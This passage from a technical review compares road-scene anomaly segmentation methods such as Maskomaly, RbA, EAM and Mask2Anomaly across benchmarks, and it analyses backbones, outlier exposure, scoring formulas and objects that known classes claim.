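| EAM | None | 76.3 | 93.9 | Not reported |
| RbA | Mapillary and pasted objects | 94.5 | 4.6 | 51.9 |
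| EAM | Mapillary and pasted objects | 93.8 | 4.1 | 60.9 |

Maskomaly's lead was less consistent on other datasets. On Road Anomaly, Ackermann and colleagues report an AP 4.2 points above the best earlier method without auxiliary data. They leave RbA out of that comparison, explaining that the RbA paper's figures for other methods differ from their own. RbA had an AP of 78.45 without outlier exposure, against 70.9 for Maskomaly. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Static, Maskomaly's AP was 69.5, well below EAM's 87.3.

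StreetHazards is a harder test, with 1,500 images and a wide variety of unknown objects. Maskomaly reached an AP of 23.5 and an FPR95 of 19.6 without training on StreetHazards scenes. The best earlier method without outlier data was a version of DenseHybrid trained on those scenes, which had a worse AP (19.7) but a better FPR95 (17.4). With outlier data, DenseHybrid reached an AP of 30.2 and an FPR95 of 13.0. Maskomaly's backbone is much larger than DenseHybrid's, which makes its advantage in AP over the version without outlier data harder to interpret.

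The extra computation takes 182 milliseconds per image in unoptimised code on a desktop processor. A graphics-card version takes 0.48 milliseconds but omits the border rule, which has to compare every pair of known-class masks.

The 2026 extension with road polygons and CLIP includes a rerun of Maskomaly, and some of the results differ from the original ones. On Road Anomaly, AP was similar at 73.19, but FPR95 was 28.87 instead of 11.9. AP fell to 53.06 on Fishyscapes Static and was only 17.20 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, which the rerun added. The extension's description of Maskomaly gives 0.7 as an example of the confidence limit for known-class queries, compared with 0.3 in the original, which could explain part of the difference.

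The low score on Lost and Found may also reflect the choice of queries. Objects in the anomaly track are much larger on average, so a query that outlines a cow near the camera may miss a small box far away. But the rerun reached an AP of 88.47 on the 30 validation images of the obstacle track, where objects are also small, so size cannot fully explain the low score.

### Is the method zero-shot?

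A zero-shot method handles a category without having seen examples of it. Ackermann and colleagues call Maskomaly zero-shot because it requires no training on unknown objects. This is true of its weights, but its acceptance score and ground queries both depend on ten images in which the unknown objects are labelled. Chan and colleagues supplied these images so that users could check whether their own methods work with the benchmark's code.

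Ackermann and colleagues needed the labels to find the useful queries. The selection is also specific to one trained network, because query 49 has no fixed meaning across training runs. Anyone who retrains Mask2Former would need labelled unknown objects to select new queries.

However, selecting queries this way uses only a little information from the ten images. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four queries from 100, which leaves far less room for memorising particular objects than even RbA's light tuning of 0.21% of the weights. The good results on the 100 test images show that the chosen queries also work on new scenes from the same benchmark.

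Others have classified the method differently. *Prior2Former* (2025) groups it with RbA as mask rejection "after tuning on OOD data" (out-of-distribution data, meaning examples of unknown objects). This is inaccurate if "tuning" means changing weights, but it is right that the method depends on such examples. A table on Ackermann and colleagues' conference poster marks Maskomaly as using auxiliary data. This is probably a mistake, because another table on the poster marks it as using none.

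Maskomaly would be more accurately described as training-free, with queries selected on ten labelled images. The version closest to a method without labelled unknown objects is rejection with the border rule, which had an AP of 58.4 on the anomaly track. RbA reached 86.1 without outlier exposure, and ObsNet reached 75.4. Maskomaly's lead over these methods, with an AP of 93.4, therefore depends on the queries chosen from the validation images. This result shows how much a few labelled examples can add to an unchanged network, but it does not show that Maskomaly is better when such examples are unavailable.

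RbA's development also used labelled unknown objects. Nayal and colleagues compared four decoder depths on Road Anomaly, and Ackermann and colleagues count 30 of that dataset's 60 images in the anomaly track's test set. A choice between four depths carries much less information than a choice of queries, but RbA's choice was based partly on test images, whereas Maskomaly's ten images are separate from the test set.

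### Why rejection was weaker here than in RbA

Nayal and colleagues get strong results from rejection alone, while Ackermann and colleagues find it weak until they add selected masks. Both start from Mask2Former networks trained on Cityscapes. These are the results on Road Anomaly without outlier exposure or selected masks:

| Rejection score | Network | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly, without border rule | Swin-L, standard decoder | 45.3 | 19.3 |
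| EAM | Swin-L | 66.7 | 13.4 |
| Maximum logit | Swin-B, one decoder layer | 77.31 | 16.90 |
| RbA | Swin-B, one decoder layer | 78.45 | 11.83 |

Much of RbA's high AP comes from Nayal and colleagues' network. On the same network, the simple maximum-logit score gets within about one point of RbA, so summing over the classes and applying tanh cannot explain a gap of 33 points. Decoder depth is a likely cause, because extra layers made detection worse in Nayal and colleagues' tests. The larger backbone is a less likely cause, because Swin-L did about as well as Swin-B in their networks that were also trained on Mapillary.

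The scoring formula probably matters too, since EAM reached 66.7 with the same type of backbone as Maskomaly. Separate training runs may explain some of that difference, but Maskomaly's rejection score also discards weak evidence for known classes that EAM and RbA keep. Suppose two masks each cover a patch of unusual ground with a value of 0.9, and both queries give no-object a probability of 0.6 and road 0.35. Neither query enters Maskomaly's known-class set, so the patch gets a rejection score of 1, the highest possible. EAM adds the two road probabilities, weighted by mask value, and scores the patch at −0.63, below the 0 it gives to a pixel that no mask covers, while RbA scores the patch at −0.56.

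If this happens often, large areas of ordinary ground will tie with unknown objects at the top of Maskomaly's ranking. That would lower AP a great deal but affect FPR95 less. The results are consistent with this. With the border rule, Maskomaly's rejection score has a much lower AP than maximum logit on Nayal and colleagues' network, but a slightly better (lower) FPR95. Such ties would also explain why adding a few ground queries by hand raised AP on Road Anomaly by almost eight points.

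## What produced the jump on the benchmarks

RbA, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and Maskomaly differ from earlier methods in several ways, any of which could have raised their benchmark scores. They predict regions instead of classifying pixels, and they score a pixel by how weakly it matches the known classes. All except Mask2Anomaly use a newer backbone for their main results, and all except Maskomaly get their best results after training on pasted objects.

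The size of the jump depends on the test set. Among methods trained on outlier data, RbA raised the best AP from 85.5 to 90.9 on the anomaly track and from 87.1 to 91.8 on the obstacle track. On Road Anomaly, Nayal and colleagues report that RbA scored 41 points higher than PEBAL.

The gap on Road Anomaly may be much smaller than it appears. For maximised entropy, the strongest entrant in the benchmark's first results, Rai and colleagues report an AP of 48.85 and an FPR95 of 31.77 on this set, while Ackermann and Sakaridis report 79.7 and 19.3. Ackermann and Sakaridis probably ran the method themselves, since they also computed a new metric for it. If their figures are right, a per-pixel network with an older backbone was already within six AP points of RbA, and the gain on Road Anomaly was about as modest as on the two tracks with private labels.

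### The backbone

Nayal and colleagues trained RbA with five backbones and kept the other settings the same. WideResNet-38 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer. The other three are transformers, which use attention to relate different parts of an image. Each cell shows AP / FPR95, and "tuned" means with outlier exposure.

| Backbone | Road Anomaly, untuned | Road Anomaly, tuned | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, untuned | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, tuned |
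|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-38 | 21.6 / 90.0 | 52.0 / 43.8 | 24.8 / 76.3 | 44.6 / 13.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 / 82.7 | 61.9 / 37.2 | 30.1 / 26.3 | 47.1 / 12.7 |
| Multiscale ViT | 57.2 / 85.8 | 73.1 / 24.9 | 47.8 / 59.8 | 63.7 / 6.2 |
| Mix Transformer | 65.7 / 24.6 | 78.1 / 12.4 | 40.3 / 23.0 | 51.3 / 17.1 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 |

Before tuning, AP on Road Anomaly ranges from 21.6 to 78.5, although all five networks use the same mask decoder and scoring method. With WideResNet-38, RbA barely beats the 20.59 that maximum softmax reached on a per-pixel ResNet-101. Mask classification and rejection therefore do not produce a high AP by themselves.

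A larger backbone does not always help. The *MODEL ZOO* page for RbA's code lists an untuned version with Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B. On Road Anomaly, AP is slightly higher than with Swin-B, at 79.68, but FPR95 rises from 11.83 to 15.02. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP falls from 60.96 to 58.61 and FPR95 rises from 10.63 to 71.79.

Better segmentation of the known classes does not explain the jump either. Ackermann and Sakaridis report an mIoU of about 83% on Cityscapes for both Mask2Former and DeepLabV3+, the per-pixel network behind many earlier methods. So two networks can separate the 19 known classes equally well and still differ greatly in how well they separate those classes from everything else.

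The backbone comparison has some weaknesses. Nayal and colleagues do not report mIoU for the five versions, so the WideResNet-38 version may just have trained badly. They developed RbA with Swin-B, and their choice of a single decoder layer may suit it better than the other backbones. The five backbones also differ in design, size and possibly pretraining, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these factors.

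### Masks and pixels on the same backbone

Grcić and colleagues tested region-level prediction directly by keeping the Swin-L backbone and changing only the decoder. On the Lost and Found validation set, the per-pixel network reached an AP of 4.1 and Mask2Former with the maximum-logit score reached 51.2, so the modern backbone was of little use in this test without masks.

Published results allow rougher comparisons on three other backbones. Nayal and colleagues list a per-pixel ResNet-101 scored by the entropy of its softmax probabilities. They also list GMMSeg, which classifies pixels by modelling the typical features of each class as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and uses SegFormer, a network with a Mix Transformer backbone.

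The comparison for WideResNet-38 uses PEBAL. Ackermann and Sakaridis list PEBAL under DeepLabV3+ but do not name its backbone separately. They note that most approaches, including DenseHybrid and maximised entropy, pair DeepLabV3+ with WideResNet-38, so the last row assumes that PEBAL does too. The figures are AP / FPR95.

| Backbone and training | Per-pixel method | Road Anomaly, per-pixel | Road Anomaly, RbA | Lost and Found, per-pixel | Lost and Found, RbA |
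|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, no outlier exposure | Softmax entropy | 22.38 / 68.15 | 38.1 / 82.7 | 13.91 / 44.85 | 30.1 / 26.3 |
| Mix Transformer, no outlier exposure | GMMSeg | 57.65 / 44.34 | 65.7 / 24.6 | 50.03 / 12.55 | 40.3 / 23.0 |
| WideResNet-38, outlier exposure | PEBAL | 44.41 / 37.98 | 52.0 / 43.8 | 64.43 / 6.56 | 44.6 / 13.4 |

On Road Anomaly, RbA has a higher AP with every backbone, by 16, 8 and 8 points. On Lost and Found, its AP is 16 points higher with ResNet-101 but 10 points lower with Mix Transformer and 20 points lower with WideResNet-38. Its FPR95 is worse in four of the six comparisons. The training and the scores also differ within each row, so these gaps do not measure the effect of masks exactly. Even so, the gains on Road Anomaly are much smaller than the 33-point difference between tuned RbA with WideResNet-38 and with Swin-B.

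GMMSeg, which has no masks, reaches an AP of 50.03 on Lost and Found, close to Mask2Former's 51.2 in the Swin-L experiment. A per-pixel network can therefore make good use of a transformer backbone. The very low AP of 4.1 may reflect a weakness of ordinary pixel classifiers and their scores more than a weakness of all methods without masks.

Masks do not guarantee that a method finds whole objects. On the obstacle track, Rai and colleagues measured a mean component F1 of 4.8 for a standard Mask2Former, lower than the 6.25 they list for per-pixel maximum softmax. On the anomaly track, Mask2Former beat maximum softmax, 15.3 to 5.37. Mask2Anomaly reached 69.8 on the obstacle track and 48.6 on the anomaly track, so most of its improvement came from changes made after the switch to masks.

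### Rival scores on one network

On the same untuned Swin-B network, RbA beats maximum logit by only 1.1 points of AP on Road Anomaly and 2.4 points on Lost and Found. The choice of scoring method has a larger effect on false alarms. RbA lowers FPR95 by 5 points on Road Anomaly and by more than half on Lost and Found.

The main comparison of scores by Nayal and colleagues is between the tuned RbA and the untuned maximum logit, which makes RbA's advantage look larger than it is. RbA's AP on Road Anomaly is 8.1 points higher, but only 1.1 points come from the score, and the other 7.0 come from training on pasted objects.

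The same comparison includes PEBAL and DenseHybrid on the Swin-B network. Nayal and colleagues used the same pasting procedure for all three methods and tuned the same small mask and class layers, plus an extra output for DenseHybrid.

| Method on Swin-B Mask2Former | mIoU | Road Anomaly AP / FPR95 | Lost and Found AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, untuned | 82.25 | 77.31 / 16.90 | 58.52 / 22.14 |
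| RbA, untuned | 82.25 | 78.45 / 11.83 | 60.96 / 10.63 |
| PEBAL | 75.32 | 79.01 / 7.21 | 62.67 / 25.60 |
| DenseHybrid | 80.27 | 78.57 / 12.28 | 36.94 / 21.12 |
| RbA, tuned | 82.20 | 85.42 / 6.92 | 70.81 / 6.30 |

Moving to this network raised PEBAL's AP on Road Anomaly from 44.41 to 79.01. However, the network already reached 77.31 with a simple score before PEBAL's training, so that training added less than two points of AP, though it more than halved FPR95. On Lost and Found, the move lowered AP slightly from 64.43 and raised FPR95 from 6.56 to 25.60.

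PEBAL's settings do not seem to suit Mask2Former, which may explain part of the drop in mIoU. PEBAL's training loss pushes the energy, −log Σ_k exp(L_k), below −3.5 on normal pixels and above −2.5 on pasted ones. But Mask2Former's class scores L_k cannot be negative, so with 19 classes the energy cannot exceed −log 19 ≈ −2.94, and no pasted pixel can reach −2.5.

Normal pixels have a similar problem. A pixel that scores 1 for car and 0 for each of the other 18 classes has an energy of −log(18 + e) = −3.03. For the energy to reach −3.5, the car score would have to rise to about 2.7, which only several overlapping car masks could produce. The loss can also lower the energy by raising the other classes' scores. Each class's share of the upward push is proportional to exp(L_k), so the other 18 classes together receive 87% of it at this pixel.

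The ordinary segmentation losses counteract these changes, but the drop in mIoU from 82.25 to 75.32 suggests that they did so only partly. With limits suited to Mask2Former, PEBAL might have kept more of its mIoU and come closer to tuned RbA. The comparison therefore does not show that RbA's score or loss accounts for the full six-point gap in AP.

### Outlier exposure

Tuning with pasted objects improves RbA on all five backbones, and it adds more points of AP where the backbone is weaker. On Road Anomaly, the gain is 30.4 points with WideResNet-38, 23.8 with ResNet-101, 15.9 with Multiscale ViT, 12.4 with Mix Transformer and 6.9 with Swin-B.

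These gains look more alike as a share of the gap between untuned AP and 100. Tuning closes 39% of a 78.4-point gap with WideResNet-38 and 32% of a 21.5-point gap with Swin-B, and the other three backbones fall in between. Outlier exposure thus has a similar relative effect on every backbone, but it does not make up for a weak one, since tuned RbA with WideResNet-38 still has a much lower AP than untuned RbA with Swin-B.

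The effect also depends on how a method uses the pasted objects. Nayal and colleagues tried five losses with the Swin-B network, and these raised AP on Road Anomaly by 1.5 to 7.0 points. DenseHybrid's training lowered AP on Lost and Found to 36.94, compared with 58.52 for maximum logit on the untuned network.

The effect of outlier exposure is harder to isolate in EAM because the tuned version was also trained on Mapillary. Maskomaly came close to tuned EAM's AP on the anomaly track with only ten labelled images and no pasted objects. Outlier exposure reliably improves RbA, but other information about unknown objects can sometimes replace it.

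### Why a ResNet-50 was enough for Mask2Anomaly

Mask2Anomaly is the main counterexample to the idea that a strong backbone caused the jump. With a ResNet-50, it reaches an AP of 79.70 and an FPR95 of 13.45 on Road Anomaly. Tuned RbA with the larger ResNet-101 does worse, with an AP of 61.9 and an FPR95 of 37.2. Both methods paste objects from 300 COCO images.

Rai and colleagues also used the Lost and Found validation set to compare standard Mask2Former networks of different sizes with a version of Mask2Anomaly that uses only global masked attention. None of these networks was trained on pasted objects.

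| Network | Backbone | Trained parameters | Operations per image | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mask2Former | ResNet-50 | 44 million | 226 billion | 10.60 | 89.35 |
| Standard Mask2Former | ResNet-101 | 63 million | 293 billion | 9.11 | 45.83 |
| Standard Mask2Former | Swin-T | 42 million | 232 billion | 24.54 | 37.98 |
| Standard Mask2Former | Swin-S | 69 million | 313 billion | 30.96 | 36.78 |
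| Global masked attention | ResNet-50 | 23 million | 258 billion | 32.35 | 25.95 |

Among the standard networks, the type of backbone again matters more than its size. Networks with Swin-T and ResNet-50 backbones have nearly the same number of parameters and operations, but AP is more than twice as high with Swin-T. The much larger ResNet-101 has a slightly lower AP than ResNet-50, although its FPR95 is far better.

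Global masked attention lets a ResNet-50 outperform Swin-S slightly in AP and clearly in FPR95. This suggests that a change to the decoder can compensate for an older backbone. However, part of the advantage may come from the backbone, which was pretrained without labels using Barlow Twins and then frozen, so training on Cityscapes could not erase general features that help tell unknown objects from known ones.

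Other training details matter too. Without outlier exposure, RbA with ResNet-101 had an AP of 30.1 on Lost and Found, more than three times the 9.11 in the table above. The two networks use the same type of backbone but different scores and decoder depths. Nayal and colleagues also trained on larger image crops (512 × 1024 pixels, versus 380 × 760 for Mask2Anomaly). On Swin-B, the choice between the two scores changed AP by only 2.4 points, so most of the difference probably comes from something other than the score. When comparing results across papers, it is easy to credit a new component with an effect that comes from the training recipe.

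### Shared test images and conflicting figures

Ackermann and Sakaridis count 30 images that appear in both Road Anomaly and the anomaly track, making up half of Road Anomaly and 30% of the anomaly track. The two sets are therefore not independent tests, and good results on both are weaker confirmation than they appear.

The overlap also makes the anomaly track's labels less private than intended. A team that chooses settings using Road Anomaly's public labels, as Nayal and colleagues did, is in effect tuning partly on the anomaly track. Nayal and colleagues also compared backbones and scores only on public images, 60 from Road Anomaly and 100 from Lost and Found.

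The original RbA paper reports an AP of 90.9 on the anomaly track, while the table by Ackermann and Sakaridis lists 94.5. The higher figure is for the version with extra Mapillary training, from the *Supplementary Material for "RbA"*. Their table does not mention the extra data, which accounts for about 3.5 points of AP.

HyperAI's online results table, *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly*, lists RbA with an AP of 90.28 and an FPR95 of 4.92, compared with 85.42 and 6.92 in the paper. The better scores may again come from the network trained with extra Mapillary data, but the table does not give the training data.

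For DenseHybrid on Road Anomaly, Rai and colleagues report an AP of 31.39 and an FPR95 of 63.97, while Ackermann and Sakaridis report 63.9 and 43.2. The first FPR95 is almost identical to the second AP, so one of the tables may contain a copying error, or the two papers may have used different versions of DenseHybrid. Mask2Anomaly leads DenseHybrid by 48 points of AP using the first paper's figure and by 16 using the second's.

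### Where the methods stand now

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares a new method of the same name with many earlier ones. Its vision transformer starts from the weights of DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled images. The method first computes the same map as Mask2Anomaly, 1 − max_k L_k(x), then uses it to direct a separate set of queries, trained to outline unknown objects, towards suspicious areas. The training data include over 6,000 images in which background objects from Cityscapes appear on the road.

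The table combines their figures with results they leave out for the two tracks, those of EAM and of the RbA networks with extra Mapillary data. UEM, MultiShiftSeg and PixOOD are other recent methods. Results are given as AP / FPR95, and the methods are sorted by AP on the anomaly track.

| Method | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.59 / 2.51 | 90.61 / 0.07 | 94.13 / 3.96 |
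| UNO | 96.33 / 1.98 | 93.20 / 0.20 | 88.50 / 7.40 |
| UEM | 95.58 / 4.70 | 94.38 / 0.10 | 92.86 / 8.95 |
| RbA, Swin-B, with Mapillary | 94.46 / 4.60 | 93.68 / 0.15 | Not reported |
| EAM | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 | 69.40 / 7.70 |
| RbA, Swin-L, with Mapillary | 93.78 / 4.59 | 95.12 / 0.08 | Not reported |
| Maskomaly | 93.35 / 6.87 | Not reported | 70.9 / 11.9 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.92 / 4.90 | 95.29 / 0.07 | 90.17 / 7.54 |
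| RbA, original | 90.90 / 11.60 | 91.80 / 0.50 | 85.42 / 6.92 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.70 / 14.60 | 93.30 / 0.20 | 79.70 / 13.45 |
| PixOOD | 68.88 / 54.33 | 88.90 / 0.30 | 96.39 / 4.30 |

None of the four original methods still leads on any of these sets, but on the two tracks they are not far behind. UNO, which extends EAM with a learned class for unknown objects, is within 0.3 points of LARAD on the anomaly track and has a lower FPR95. On the obstacle track, the Swin-L version of RbA is within 0.2 points of the leader, MultiShiftSeg, and LARAD has a lower AP than RbA, EAM and Mask2Anomaly.

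PixOOD, which makes its decisions pixel by pixel, has the highest AP on Road Anomaly, so a high AP on that set does not require masks. But its AP is 28 points lower on the anomaly track, even though the two sets share 30 images, so the other images there must be much harder for it. Maskomaly and EAM instead have an AP more than 20 points higher on the anomaly track than on Road Anomaly, so a method's ranking on one set is a poor guide to its ranking on the other.

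Some comparisons by Mu and colleagues are misleading. For Maskomaly on Road Anomaly, they list an AP of 80.80, which comes from the setting chosen with the test labels, instead of the default setting's 70.9. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, they list 70.81 for RbA on the validation images but 46.04 for Mask2Anomaly on the test images. Mask2Anomaly reaches 69.41 on the validation images, almost the same as RbA.

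### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing comparisons suggest that the backbone contributed most to RbA's high AP on Road Anomaly, followed by outlier exposure, and that the choice of score contributed much less than either. The contribution of masks is harder to isolate because Mask2Former both predicts regions and allows every known class to have a low score at the same pixel. An ordinary per-pixel softmax does not allow this, so RbA's rejection rule would have almost nothing to measure if it were applied to softmax probabilities.

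A good experiment would therefore compare three decoders: an ordinary per-pixel softmax classifier, a per-pixel classifier with 19 separate yes-or-no outputs, and Mask2Former. Each would run on the same four backbones, for example WideResNet-38, ResNet-50, Swin-B and a DINOv2 transformer. That makes 12 combinations, or 36 networks with three training runs each. All would use the same Cityscapes images, crop size and number of training steps.

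Each network would then have an untuned version and a version tuned on the same pasted objects. Computing several scores on each version requires no further training. Additional runs with ResNet-50 could compare ordinary pretraining with Barlow Twins, each with a frozen and a trainable backbone. These runs would show how much of Mask2Anomaly's result comes from its attention and how much from its features.

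The test images should be new, with private labels and no overlap with Road Anomaly, and the results should include component F1 as well as AP and FPR95. If the per-pixel classifier with yes-or-no outputs matched Mask2Former, the benefit would come from allowing a pixel to get a "no" for every class, and regions would add little. If Mask2Former stayed ahead by a similar margin on every backbone, region-level prediction would have its own effect. If it led only on Swin-B and DINOv2, the jump would depend on combining masks with a modern backbone.

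## Unknown objects that a known class claims

A rejection score can detect an unknown object only if every known class has a low score there. Suppose one mask covers a deer with a value of 0.98 and the mask's query gives person a probability of 0.95. The class score for person is then 0.93, which is enough to make the deer look known even if the other 18 classes score zero. RbA, EAM and Mask2Anomaly all give the deer about the same low anomaly score as a real pedestrian. Changing the formula cannot separate the two if the network's outputs are the same for both.

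A known class can claim an unknown object because the object resembles that class, as a tractor resembles a truck, or because the mask of the surrounding class, usually road, extends over the object even though it looks nothing like that class.

### Lookalikes

Nayal and colleagues published three kinds of failure for RbA and give high similarity to the known classes as a common reason.

- **Tractors and boats.** RbA marks parts of these objects as unknown but not the whole object, because they resemble cars and trucks. PEBAL does segment them, but with more false alarms elsewhere, and DenseHybrid's maps of them are patchy.
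- **Distant animals.** RbA labels some animals far from the camera as pedestrians. Nayal and colleagues attribute this to the large number of pedestrians in the training data and to the similar look of legged animals.
- **A toy car.** The network confidently labels a toy car on the road as a car. Nayal and colleagues point out that a small car in an image can be either a toy or a real car far away.

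These explanations are plausible, but Nayal and colleagues did not test them. They could have trained a network on fewer pedestrians, for example, and counted how many distant animals it still labelled as people. Mask2Anomaly misses trailers and carriages, which fits the same pattern, although its refinement mask can also erase objects that don't resemble any known class.

### How many unknown pixels lie in known-class masks

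Ackermann and Sakaridis report that over 50% of the unknown pixels on Fishyscapes Lost and Found belong to a known-class mask, compared with over 90% of the known pixels. They use this result to explain why rejection alone works poorly on that dataset.

The 50% figure probably overstates the problem, because the definition behind it assigns each pixel to the mask with the highest value there, even if that value is only 0.05.

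EAM's results suggest that most of these claims are weak. With the same type of network and no outlier exposure, EAM has an FPR95 of 20.5 on the validation images, which means that 95% of the unknown pixels score above about 80% of the normal pixels. If over half of the unknown pixels belong to known-class masks, at least 45% of all unknown pixels both belong to such a mask and score that high.

The histogram by Grcić and colleagues splits the unknown pixels into a group with high mask values and a group with low ones. It shows how strongly a mask covers each pixel but not whether the mask has a known label. Counting the unknown pixels that have both a high mask value and a confident known label would measure the problem directly.

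### Why small obstacles are exposed

According to Chan and colleagues, an average object in the Lost and Found validation set covers 0.13% of the image. In a two-megapixel image, that is about 2,700 pixels, or a square 52 pixels wide. This square is less than two cells wide on Mask2Former's coarsest feature map, which is at 1/32 of the image's resolution and is the only map RbA's single decoder layer uses. The final masks use a finer map at 1/4 resolution, where the square is 13 cells wide. But the smallest objects on the obstacle track cover only about 50 pixels, so they are less than two cells wide even on this map.

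Such an object is also surrounded by road, so the features around it support the road label. Ordinary training does little to correct a road mask that spreads too far. If the mask covers 700,000 pixels, extending it over a 2,700-pixel object adds only about 0.4% to its area, which barely changes the loss. Distant lookalikes are also harder to recognise, because an animal far away has too few pixels to show its fur or horns.

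Small size is not decisive, though. Untuned RbA has a higher AP and a lower FPR95 on the obstacle track than on the anomaly track, where objects are about 40 times larger on average. But the obstacle track scores only the road area, which removes many possible false alarms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Chan and colleagues broke down their benchmark results by object size and found that all of the first methods entered had difficulty with smaller objects. The papers on RbA, EAM and Maskomaly don't report results by object size or by similarity to the known classes, so the evidence of which objects these three methods miss is mostly selected example images.

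### One label for a whole mask

A per-pixel network might label most of a tractor as truck but give no class a high probability on the large rear wheels, so the wheels still get a high anomaly score. Mask2Former instead gives each mask a single set of class probabilities. If one mask covers the whole tractor and its query gives truck a probability of 0.95, the wheels get the same confident label as the cab.

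On Road Anomaly, Ackermann and Sakaridis found that over 85% of the masks had a class with a probability of at least 0.9. They also note that a small change in Maskomaly's threshold can add an entire region to its detections, which makes its precision-recall curve less smooth than that of maximised entropy, a per-pixel method.

A wrong label affects the whole mask but not always the whole object, because masks can cover an unknown object unevenly, as in RbA's partly detected tractors. Labelling whole masks also helps the method when the label is right, because the whole object then stands out at once.

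### How a sixth missed object changes FPR95

Errors on whole objects have an odd effect on the benchmark figures. Suppose a test set has 100 unknown objects of 1,000 pixels each and 600,000 normal pixels, so the share of unknown pixels is about the same as on the anomaly track. Known classes claim some of the objects completely, and these score lower than 90% of the normal pixels. The rest score higher than every normal pixel.

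| Objects claimed by known classes | AP | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 95.8 | 0 | 97.4 |
| 6 | 94.9 | 90 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 82.9 | 90 | 88.9 |

With five claimed objects, the other 95 contain exactly 95% of the unknown pixels, so the threshold can stay above the scores of all normal pixels. With six, the remaining 94 contain less than 95%, so the threshold has to drop to the score of a claimed object, and 540,000 normal pixels score higher than that. FPR95 jumps from 0 to 90%, while AP falls by less than one point.

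FPR95 is then the same for six claimed objects as for 20. Component F1, calculated here with a threshold just above the normal pixels' scores, falls roughly in proportion to the number of missed objects.

### Does this explain EAM's result?

Without outlier exposure, EAM has an AP of 76.3 and an FPR95 of 93.9 on the anomaly track. Grcić and colleagues suspect that a few highly confident misses cause the high FPR95. Their evidence is that the false-positive rate is only 20% at the threshold that catches 90% of the unknown pixels. Catching another 5% of the unknown pixels therefore means flagging another 74% of all normal pixels, the same kind of jump as in the example.

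EAM's formula also supports this explanation, because the missed pixels could score this low only if masks with confident known labels covered them.

Completely missing just two large objects could produce an FPR95 above 90%. Unknown objects make up 13.8% of all pixels in the 100 images, or about 14 full images, and 5% of that is 0.7 of an image. Chan and colleagues report that the unknown areas range from 0.5% to 40% of an image. If all images were the same size, two objects of 40% each would contain almost 6% of the unknown pixels.

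Some unknown pixels must score as more familiar than a typical piece of road or building. Suppose instead that the unknown pixels that known classes claim had the same spread of scores as normal pixels. At a 20% false-positive rate, 80% of the claimed pixels would fall below the threshold. Those would be the 10% of unknown pixels that are missed, so known classes would claim 12.5% of all unknown pixels. The FPR95 would then be 60%, well below the actual 93.9%.

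Overlapping masks could cause this. If a car mask and a truck mask both fully cover a tractor, each with a label probability of 0.9, EAM gives it −1.8, compared with about −1 for the middle of a real car. Alternatively, the unfamiliar scenes may weaken the scores of normal pixels, so that a confidently mislabelled object ranks below most of them. Grcić and colleagues do not identify the objects, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

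Confident misses explain the FPR95 but only part of the low AP. At 90% recall, a false-positive rate of 20% corresponds to a precision of about 43%, so more than half of the flagged pixels are false alarms. The last tenth of the unknown pixels to be flagged can account for at most about 9 of the 23.7 points between EAM's AP and 100. The other 15 or so come from normal pixels that score too high.

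### What outlier exposure repairs

Grcić and colleagues acknowledge that EAM can have a poor FPR95 when an unknown object resembles a known class, but say that training on pasted objects reduces the problem. FPR95 fell to 4.1 on the anomaly track, although the extra Mapillary training may have contributed.

On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test set, however, the same changes raised AP from 9.4 to 63.5 but lowered FPR95 only from 41.5 to 39.2. Many more unknown pixels ranked near the top, but a small group remained almost as hard to detect as before. UNO's learned class for unknown objects lowered FPR95 to 2.7. Apparently, evidence that an object is unknown can outweigh a known class's false claim that training on pasted objects failed to remove.

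RbA's component results also suggest that the benefit of outlier exposure depends on the type of object. The benchmark reports the average overlap between true objects and predictions, and the average precision of the predicted components. On the obstacle track, outlier exposure raised overlap from 47.4 to 58.4, so RbA covered the small obstacles better, while precision rose only from 56.2 to 58.8. On the anomaly track, overlap hardly changed (56.3 to 55.7), but precision rose from 41.4 to 52.1. That gain came from fewer or cleaner false alarms, with no sign of better coverage of the large animals and vehicles.

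One possible reason is feature collapse, in which a network maps an unknown object to the same features as a known class. RbA's tuning leaves the features fixed, so it cannot separate a tractor from a truck if both have the same features. The version of RbA with extra Mapillary training, which can change the features, has higher overlap on the anomaly track (64.9) but lower precision (47.5), so a more permissive threshold may explain some of the increase in overlap.

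Overlap between pasted and test objects can also inflate results, as Grcić and colleagues note. If the pasted set contains cows, better detection of cows at test time is weak evidence that the network will detect tractors better. A stricter test would leave every lookalike of a known vehicle out of the pasted set, then measure how many of these lookalikes the network finds.

### Depth and scale

Nayal and colleagues suggest using depth or scale to tell toy cars from real ones. Suppose a camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A toy car 0.3 metres wide at a distance of 5 metres and a real car 1.8 metres wide at 30 metres both appear 120 pixels wide. But the toy touches the road 480 pixels below the horizon, and the real car 80 pixels below. A single image can therefore contain enough information to separate the two if the road is flat and the horizon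 is known.

Depth would help less with a tractor labelled as a truck, because the two are about the same size, or with a deer labelled as a person, because a deer can be as tall as a child. It would help more with a box inside the road mask, because the box's surface rises above the road even if its colour matches.

Nayal and colleagues propose depth and video as future work but report no experiments with either. Chan and colleagues ran the methods in their first comparison on a dataset of small obstacles designed for several sensors, including LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. All the methods did poorly, but they did not use the LiDAR data, and the dataset is deliberately hard for cameras, with poor lighting for example. The result shows a weakness of cameras but does not show that depth would fix it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving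 datasets, lists a newer 3D dataset for anomaly segmentation, Spotting the Unexpected, that could be used to test whether depth helps.

*Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road* (2025) takes another route and adds MaskCLIP, an outside model, to Mask2Anomaly's architecture.

### Counting missed objects

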